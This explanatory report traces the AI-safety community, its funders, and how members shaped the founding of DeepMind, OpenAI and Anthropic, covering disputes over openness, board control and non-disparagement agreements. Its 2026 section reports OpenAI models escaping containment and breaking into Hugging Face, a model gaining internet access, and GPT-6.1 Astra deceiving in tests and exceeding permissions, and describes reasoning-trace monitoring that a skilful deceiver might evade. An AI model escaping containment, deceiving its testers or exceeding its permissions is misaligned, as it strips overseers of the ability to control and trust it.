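# The AI-safety community and the frontier labs its members founded

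## Who makes up the AI-safety community, and which labs did its members found?

The AI-safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, forum writers and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2010, people from this network, or people who took its warnings seriously, have founded several frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known frontier labs are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The community has never agreed on whether founding these labs made a catastrophe more or less likely.

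The worry starts from the premise that people may plausibly build systems this century that can do many or even all of the cognitive tasks humans do, as GiveWell cautiously put it in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. Members of the community fear that such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended and be too capable for anyone to correct. They also fear that somebody might deliberately use one to do harm on a vast scale. Many expect AI systems to take over the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), which could leave little time to fix mistakes.

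### Roots, forums and money

The earliest influence on the AI-safety community was the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that he at first advocated speeding up "the singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and shifted its focus to the dangers of such machines. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

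LessWrong, the forum that grew up around those essays, is home to the "rationalists", who write about how to reason well and where reasoning goes wrong. Many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, now publish there first. The Alignment Forum, a stricter offshoot, admits people who have won the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough to qualify.

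Most of the AI-safety community's money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers try to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, where a donation or a career does the most good. They started with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, and AI became one of their top priorities later. Members debate these questions on the EA Forum. The movement's best-known public commitment is the Giving What We Can pledge, whose signatories promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

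By Open Philanthropy's own account, Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune. The two organisations incubated Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of AI-safety work and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By Transformer's count, it has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024. Another large donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was already warning about AI in 2011. A blogger who heard him at a physics conference in Copenhagen described his fear that machines superior to people would wipe them out in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011).

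University scientists joined slowly. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips because it has no other goal. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley on keeping AI compatible with human interests. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics still dismissed the subject as "very fringe". That has changed, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Much of the research now happens inside the labs or in non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models.

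The AI-safety community is small, and its members cluster around San Francisco Bay and in London. Their circles of colleagues, funders, friends and spouses overlap. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that this closeness speeds up collaboration but warns that it lets people mistake groupthink for truth. The closeness also makes it hard to tell who belongs. Nobody keeps a membership list, so anyone asking whether a founder belonged has to judge from pledges, friendships, jobs and grants.

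### Capability work and safety work

Four terms recur in arguments about the labs. *Capability work* is research, engineering, fundraising or publicity that makes AI systems more powerful or brings more powerful ones sooner. *Safety work* aims to make AI systems controllable, honest or otherwise less likely to cause catastrophe. *Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, usually AGI. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on developers to move faster and take less care because rivals might get ahead.

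Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In an interview with LessWrong the following year, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, provided that no global disaster intervened. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century. But he also thought raising the alarm could be dangerous, because by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, large companies or governments might be panicking in secret, and an arms race could follow.

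The interviewer also asked Legg whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before anyone built AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He said nobody could make a system safe without some understanding of how it would work, and he thought purely abstract analysis would stay shaky until there was something concrete to analyse. One LessWrong reader objected that researchers could first map out possible designs and verify their safety, then build only the designs they had verified. People still have much the same argument about the frontier labs.

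It is also one reason why people dispute the line between capability and safety work. If safety research needs powerful models to study, somebody has to build them, and building them becomes part of the safety plan. Open Philanthropy (2017) reasoned similarly when it judged that organisations "advancing the state of the art" would probably be essential to creating an environment for effective safety research.

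A second reason is that one technique can serve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, published an influential version of it in 2017 as a way to get machines to do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Whether the research was safety work with a commercial side effect or capability work with a safety motive depends on what one thinks would have happened without it.

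Publicity further blurs the line between safety and capability work, because a warning that AI could remake the world also gives investors and ambitious engineers a reason to get involved. The terms are still useful, since training a bigger model is clearly capability work and testing whether a model deceives its users is clearly safety work, but people disagree about how to classify much of the work in between.

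### The founders, lab by lab

The statement that members of the community "founded" a lab can mean that the founders belonged to the community, taking part in its institutions and friendships before they started the company. It can also mean only that they had absorbed its ideas, or that the company drew on the community's money and staff, whatever its founders believed. People who argue about the labs often switch between these claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal from one company to the next.

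Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded **DeepMind** in London in 2010. Legg was the link to the AI-safety community. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's institute had awarded him a $10,000 prize. When he and Hassabis went to America to raise money, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering of people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, according to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Yudkowsky helped connect the company with Peter Thiel, an investor who also donated to his institute. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess at a party in Thiel's house, and that Thiel went on to invest about $2.25 million. Tallinn's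 fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

DeepMind had some funding from the community and one founder, Legg, who associated with its members. Legg went on to lead the company's safety work, including research on a "big red button" for switching off a misbehaving machine, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Hassabis and Suleyman came from outside the community, so the founding team is better described as influenced by its ideas than as part of it. Google bought the company in 2014. In August 2026, Google announced that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

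Two fears led to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. The first was the AI-safety community's fear of superhuman machine intelligence. Sam Altman, a co-founder and later the chief executive, wrote in February of that year that it was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The second was that Google, which by then owned DeepMind, would build it first and alone. Hagey counts conversations between Altman and Thiel about DeepMind's progress among the influences on the new company. In response to these fears, the founders set up a non-profit to build safe AI and spread its benefits as widely as possible.

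The community did not share OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy recorded that it had disagreed with this approach because it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure against misuse or accident. By 2017 it was describing OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us" and had made OpenAI a large grant. OpenAI's founders took up the community's ideas, and the lab drew on the community's money and staff soon afterwards, but the claim that members of the community founded it is weak.

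There is a strong case that members of the AI-safety community founded **Anthropic**. All seven founders came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the departure in 2020 over what he later described as a lack of trust in Altman. CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (2026) reports that he was among the first people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, in 2010, and that as a graduate student at Princeton he blogged about his decision to give $10,000 through GiveWell. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* retells a story from Jared Kaplan, another founder, about a car journey he and Amodei spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

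Those early gifts are weak evidence of concern about AI, because effective altruists in 2010 were mostly concerned with poverty. Better evidence comes from a disclosure at the end of Open Philanthropy's 2017 write-up of its OpenAI grant. Amodei and Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who ran it. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later became Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy.

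A third founder, Ben Mann, published a post in 2019 explaining why he now identified as an effective altruist, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The same article reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective-altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. More than 60 current and former employees have taken the giving pledge, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. They are a small minority of the workforce but include the chief executive. Early investors included Tallinn, Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Anthropic is the only large lab that fits the phrase in every sense, because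 several founders belonged to the community, its ideas shaped the company, and the community supplied money and people.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, left in 2024 and started **Safe Superintelligence** with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only goal was to build a safe superintelligence and that it would release no products before then. Sutskever had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling systems smarter than people, which is the community's central problem. He came to that problem through machine-learning research rather than through the forums or effective altruism, so he is better described as influenced by the community than as a member of it.

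The community's contacts helped DeepMind get its first funding. Fear of DeepMind under Google's ownership then helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

### The dispute over Anthropic's candour

Anthropic's leaders tend to play down their connection with effective altruism. They have a motive to do so, because the label became a liability after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In 2023 Dario Amodei told the New York Times that he was "sympathetic" to the movement's ideas but against "dividing people up into tribes", according to CNN. Daniela Amodei went further in a 2025 interview with Wired, saying that she was not the expert on effective altruism, did not "identify with that terminology" and had the impression that the term was rather outdated. Amanda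 Askell, the philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and an early signatory of the giving pledge, told Wired that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme of the organisation.

Users of the EA Forum answered by listing the pledges, the shared house, the investors, and the effective-altruist connections of the trustees who hold some power over the company. One quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, which described them both as excited about effective altruism. Critics objected that an uninformed reader would think the company just happened to employ a few effective altruists. Few minded that she declined the label, since people are free to change what they call themselves. Several said that evasiveness about something so easy to check made them trust Anthropic less on matters that outsiders cannot check.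 Another complaint was that a movement withers if companies take staff and funding from it and never credit it.

Her defenders replied that most of the listed ties were a decade old, that signing a pledge to give to charity does not make someone part of a movement, and that being married to an expert does not make someone an expert. Some thought it unkind to cite a wedding page at all. Others were unsurprised, because executives of very large companies nearly always talk this way. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the company was vastly closer to the movement than almost any other large firm, but still vastly further from it than an effective-altruist organisation. He thought the quotations were misleading on their own, but partly blamed how journalists select them.

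The critics are right that the two answers understated a close connection. But a few sentences from one magazine interview are weak evidence of deliberate concealment, and Daniela Amodei has since given a more accurate account. She compared herself and her colleagues to people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways but have no political affiliation. Some forum users welcomed the change, while others attributed it to the mockery that followed the first version.

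### Where the two labs stand in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Google, now offer the strongest models available to the public. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, in the biggest public stock offering ever, and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Dagens PS noted, but had recovered by early December. Anthropic's founders keep a majority of the votes. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public good. Very few companies of that type have ever listed, and none of the others was close to Anthropic's size.

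## How did the community's view of OpenAI change after 2015?

The AI-safety community was divided over OpenAI at its founding in 2015 but mostly distrusted it by the end of the company's first decade. Some members welcomed it publicly in 2015 despite private doubts, while others thought from the first week that its plan was dangerous. Opinion fell furthest after the staff departures of 2020–21, the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and the news in 2024 that former employees had signed away their right to criticise the company.

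### The launch and the objection to openness

OpenAI's founders announced the lab on December 11, 2015, as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from donors including Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted their statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and share any patents with the world.

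MIRI welcomed the new lab the same day. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote in *OpenAI and other news* (2015) that he had been talking to Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, and was optimistic that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research alongside its capability work. In November 2021 he struck the sentence out, recalling that he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and had written only from the optimism. This correction came six years later, after OpenAI's reputation had suffered, so it is not decisive either, but it is a reason to be careful with the polite public statements of 2015.

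Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, criticized OpenAI more bluntly in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). A journalist had asked in an interview whether giving everyone powerful AI would empower "Dr. Evil", and Altman had replied that many AIs in many hands would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Alexander thought this missed the main danger. Nobody knew how to control a superhuman AI, so it would be better news than he expected if even a villain could do it.

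He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the tests, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and put him well ahead. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings, anyone as careless as Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

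The argument rests on two assumptions, which Alexander stated openly. The first is a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from feeble to overwhelming intelligence. He compared it to evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. Similarly, researchers might need a few basic principles to build an AI as intelligent as a cow, and then little more than extra computing power to go further. The second assumption is that AI is hard to control. Google can patch its maps when they direct a driver off a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being patched, so they have to test it carefully while it is still weak. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, because there would then be many AIs of similar strength.

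Alexander could not find a danger in keeping AI research closed that was big enough to justify the risk of giving it away. He argued that governments break up monopolies and that software costs almost nothing to copy. A company whose AI could defeat the American military before anyone noticed would be a serious threat, but he thought that scenario assumed a fast takeoff, in which case nobody should be giving the research away. He hoped OpenAI's founders knew something he did not, but feared they were acting out of desperation because the race had already begun.

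Not everyone in the community agreed with him. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) recorded disagreement on the question and thought many people had good reason to fear a concentration of power over AGI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code from openness about safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good and the long-term effects complex.

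OpenAI's leaders privately accepted more of Alexander's argument than they said publicly. Willison (2024) quoted an early email, which OpenAI released during a legal fight with Musk, in which Ilya Sutskever replied to Alexander's essay. Sutskever conceded that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to AGI, but thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The lab did become less open, which largely met the first major objection to it but meant retreating from the idea it was named after. By 2020, a former MIRI employee was counting this change in OpenAI's favour on LessWrong.

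### A grant and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, decided to work with OpenAI and recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's head, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's safety and governance work. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed the broader arrangement.

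Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership with OpenAI than about the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on risk. Through the partnership, Open Philanthropy could get to know leading researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week to argue for alignment research and close analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that safety research would gain legitimacy and offer better career options if it was done at a leading lab. When the grant came up for renewal, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the partnership was tangibly helping it become one.

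Ben Hoffman, a writer in the rationalist community, replied with *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He argued that if OpenAI's research really did lead towards superintelligence, DeepMind, which had been comfortably ahead, would have a credible competitor and could no longer stop to check its work. Each lab would trust itself more than the other, and so would have a reason to cut corners to reach superintelligence first. Published results would also bring in more competitors, some of whom might not care about safety.

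Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research was not relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from people working on the long-run problem. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre combined. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argues that OpenAI did not need the money and so must have wanted something else, which Hoffman concluded was Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

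Hoffman also wrote that he had talked to many people in the field and found nobody who would defend the original plan for OpenAI as their own opinion. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant conflicts with this less than it appears to, because Open Philanthropy was defending a partnership with an existing lab, not the decision to found it. Hoffman's argument is weakest in its assumptions that DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful and that no other rival would have appeared.

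Many of the replies were about hostility between machine-learning researchers and the community. One commenter knew a researcher at a top group who feared being murdered by rationalists more than he feared superintelligence. Another commenter begged readers never to consider violence. A developer wrote that his colleagues took the long-run problem seriously but could not see how models that struggled with simple language tasks would suddenly become a superintelligence.

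It is hard to know what the board seat achieved. Years later, an EA Forum commenter who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns among the leadership. The commenter also thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised other money sooner. Sceptics asked what clear benefit the seat had brought. Another commenter recalled hearing that there had been some benefits, but that confidentiality agreements prevented people from describing them.

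### The charter and the profit cap

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI responded to the worry about racing by promising to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also said it expected to publish less, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of capability because advocacy alone would not be enough.

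Few companies have promised to help a competitor win, and OpenAI's defenders cited the clause for years. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI, and the details were left to case-by-case agreements. The clause also did nothing to slow anyone down until AGI was about two years away.

OpenAI stopped being a pure non-profit in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and knew of no legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. It set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests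 might conflict with the mission. Karnofsky was still on the board. The change upset many people on LessWrong, although one user pointed out that OpenAI had at least not become an ordinary for-profit company.

### Confront OpenAI or keep on good terms?

The departures of 2020–21 seem to have worried people more than the new legal form did. Paul Christiano, who had run alignment research at OpenAI, left separately from Anthropic's founders, and none of them gave outsiders much explanation at the time. A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 wrote on the EA Forum that people with inside experience and a negative impression of OpenAI felt constrained in what they could say. He said this applied to him too, since he worked for a competitor.

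In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in the field, and that the harm outweighed everything else the people involved had done in their lives. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, LessWrong users then debated whether they should discuss the company in public at all.

Anna Salamon, a long-standing figure among the rationalists, said she used to hold back as if a "benevolent conspiracy" had worked out which conversations would help. She had come to doubt that it existed, and thought people needed public forums because no private one reached across the organisations. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years agreed, and said the subject had made them anxious countless times. Lincoln Quirk disagreed and preferred private conversations. He expected a public argument among people who did not know OpenAI's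 plans to have no effect on the company, but thought it might well start a culture war. He thought staff would then feel that their friends were plotting against them, those with doubts might leave, and those who stayed would listen less.

In the same thread, one commenter laid out the charges against OpenAI more clearly than Yudkowsky had. The commenter argued that OpenAI had encouraged the belief that researchers have a duty to publish their methods, made coordination harder by creating a second leading AGI lab, and attracted new competitors by publishing its work on language models. But they conceded that much of this would have happened eventually. Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to ruin. One reader argued that publishing can slow a race because a lab that can see its rivals' work has less reason to rush, much as inspections helped Russia and the United States disarm.

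Meanwhile, an EA Forum user asked why people were not "freaking out" about OpenAI. He listed options including ending donations and no longer endorsing its non-safety jobs. One commenter objected that the community had too much to lose if OpenAI became antagonistic, and shouldn't risk that over loosely argued accusations.

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the company, denied that its leaders dismissed existential risk or were unaware of race dynamics, and cited the charter's promise to assist a rival. He thought most of the disagreement was about facts. The leaders expected a slower takeoff than their critics did, had more faith in learning from experiments, and worried more about bad actors. He also noted that of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the Anthropic split, four were still at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic.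 One reader thought this was literally true but misleading, because many people who cared about safety had worked in other roles, and a substantial number of them had left with Amodei.

Some of the replies to Hilton were harsh, and one was a parody in which a cigarette company clears up misconceptions about itself. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote that systems will look fine early on and go wrong later, so a company that waits for evidence of a problem will get it too late. Another reader thought stopping a race at the last minute was much better than nothing, but could not see why the same worry did not shape OpenAI's other decisions.

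Christiano's criticism carried more weight because he had worked at OpenAI. He wrote that the company had meaningfully shortened timelines and had not adequately considered the downsides, even though plenty of safety-minded colleagues objected. He had often heard the argument inside the company that slower progress would build up an overhang of unused computing power and lead to a more sudden jump later. He thought this effect was real but that the downsides outweighed it.

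A reader commented on Hilton's post that people had signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, so the lack of criticism from insiders proved less than one might hope. Someone asked whether every employee had to sign one. The reader's comment looks more important now because the public learned much more about the agreements two years later.

Relations between the community and OpenAI had not broken down by 2023. Altman sent Soares a draft of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and Soares published his notes on it as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. In the finished version, OpenAI again offered the charter's promise and the profit cap as safeguards. In May, six months after ChatGPT made the company famous, the researcher Andrew Critch called OpenAI a net-positive influence in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) and asked people to vilify it less. Critch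 was nonetheless worried about AI, and had just signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

### The board fires Altman, and loses

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no details. The directors behind the decision were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who came with him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

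The board's power over the company had been OpenAI's main reassurance to people who disliked the 2019 structure. But the directors could not use that power against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, so board control was no longer much of a reason to trust OpenAI. Some in the community blamed the directors, who had not explained themselves and whose failure brought effective altruism a lot of bad press. Others concluded that no lab's formal safeguards would survive a conflict with its employees and investors.

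In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm it had hired to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. In May Toner said publicly that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's new chairman responded by citing the law firm's findings.

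### The 2024 departures and the silence agreements

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's team on controlling smarter-than-human AI, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved the remaining members to other groups.

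That same week the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. People who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their obligations.

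This probably changed more minds than the resignations did, because people had taken some comfort from how little former employees complained, and now they learned that many were not free to complain. It also weakened the case for handling disagreements privately, which depends on insiders being able to tell outsiders what is going wrong. In June, Kokotajlo and twelve others, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, called on all the frontier labs to give up such agreements and protect employees who raise concerns. Members of the community also began to argue about whether careers advisers should still list jobs at OpenAI.

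### Restructuring and subpoenas

At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. Former employees and charities objected, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 left the non-profit with the right to appoint the company's directors and about 26% of the shares. Investors now hold ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

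In 2024, OpenAI also cut its mission statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, removing any mention of safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) tied the loss of the word "safely" to the move to a for-profit structure. A summary of this kind does not bind a company to much, and the charter, with its section on long-term safety, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

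In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise to stand aside for a rival. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment was looser but could apply much earlier. Altman also returned to the founders' 2015 theme that AI should not leave power in a few hands, but OpenAI now meant to share power by giving people access to its products, and it had stopped promising to publish how they work. An OpenAI employee defending the company on LessWrong said such changes should be expected in a field where people keep learning, while critics thought the company was dropping its commitments as they became harder to keep.

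In October 2025 several small non-profits that had criticised OpenAI said it had subpoenaed them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including some about a California safety bill. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was entitled to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. That could justify questions about money, but it is a poor reason to ask for messages about legislation, and at least one other recipient had taken no part in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the situation did not seem great. Four years earlier, people had worried that harsh words on a forum might turn OpenAI against the community.

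### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

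OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring. Automated systems now watch the riskiest training and testing and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The monitoring includes reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that, according to research by Anthropic and others, this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew about this and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

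A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During that pause, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes exceeded its permissions, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Altman had also backed a call by Anthropic's leaders for AI companies to slow down, Free Press Journal reported.

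There is little sign that any of this won back people who had given up on OpenAI, though it should count for something with them. Critics had long suspected that the company would never give up speed for safety, but in 2026 it delayed its biggest training run and withheld a product it had been about to sell. However, both pauses followed security failures, and OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training in which models used tools. Wentworth's objection also still applies, because tests that catch a clumsy deceiver may miss a skilful one. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

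## Why did much of the community support Anthropic at its founding?

Much of the AI-safety community supported Anthropic in 2021 because people knew its founders and believed they had left OpenAI over safety. The company promised to focus on research, and most of its early money came from donors the community considered allies. People rarely argued in public about whether Anthropic should exist until early 2023, when Google invested and a public chatbot was on the way. Opinion on the forums then proved quite divided.

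### The split from OpenAI

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after four and a half years (OpenAI, 2020). Earlier that year, the lab had released its first commercial product and GPT-3, the most powerful language model at the time. In the friendly announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to collaborating with Amodei and his co-founders for years to come. OpenAI expected their new project to involve less product development and more research.

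In a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, LessWrong users worked out who else had left. Jack Clark and Chris Olah had announced their departures on Twitter, and users found others, including Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell, on LinkedIn. Someone later estimated that 90% of the people discussed in the thread had gone to Anthropic. At least eleven former OpenAI employees were there by June 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

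The first reactions were about OpenAI, since nobody in the thread knew what the new project was. One reader said the departures made OpenAI's effect on AI risk look more negative. After Christiano also left, another reader wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI. Distrust of OpenAI therefore gave Anthropic some goodwill at the start.

Accounts of why the founders left differ. OpenAI said they preferred research to products. In April 2023, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* cited people familiar with the matter who said Amodei and the others did not think OpenAI was focused enough on safety. That July, the founders told Vox they had wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up, and OpenAI declined to comment. Amodei has since spoken of differences in vision and approach, as NDTV reported, and of not trusting Altman.

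These accounts are compatible, because someone who distrusts a chief executive on safety will probably also want a different approach. But if the founders left because OpenAI was careless, their departure is decent evidence that they would make sacrifices for safety. It is much weaker evidence if they left mainly to set the direction themselves. Supporters tended to assume that carelessness was the reason, at a time when the founders had explained very little. As late as 2023, a LessWrong commenter who had heard that the dispute was about safety, and perhaps about the release of GPT-3, still called this hearsay.

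### Money and recruits

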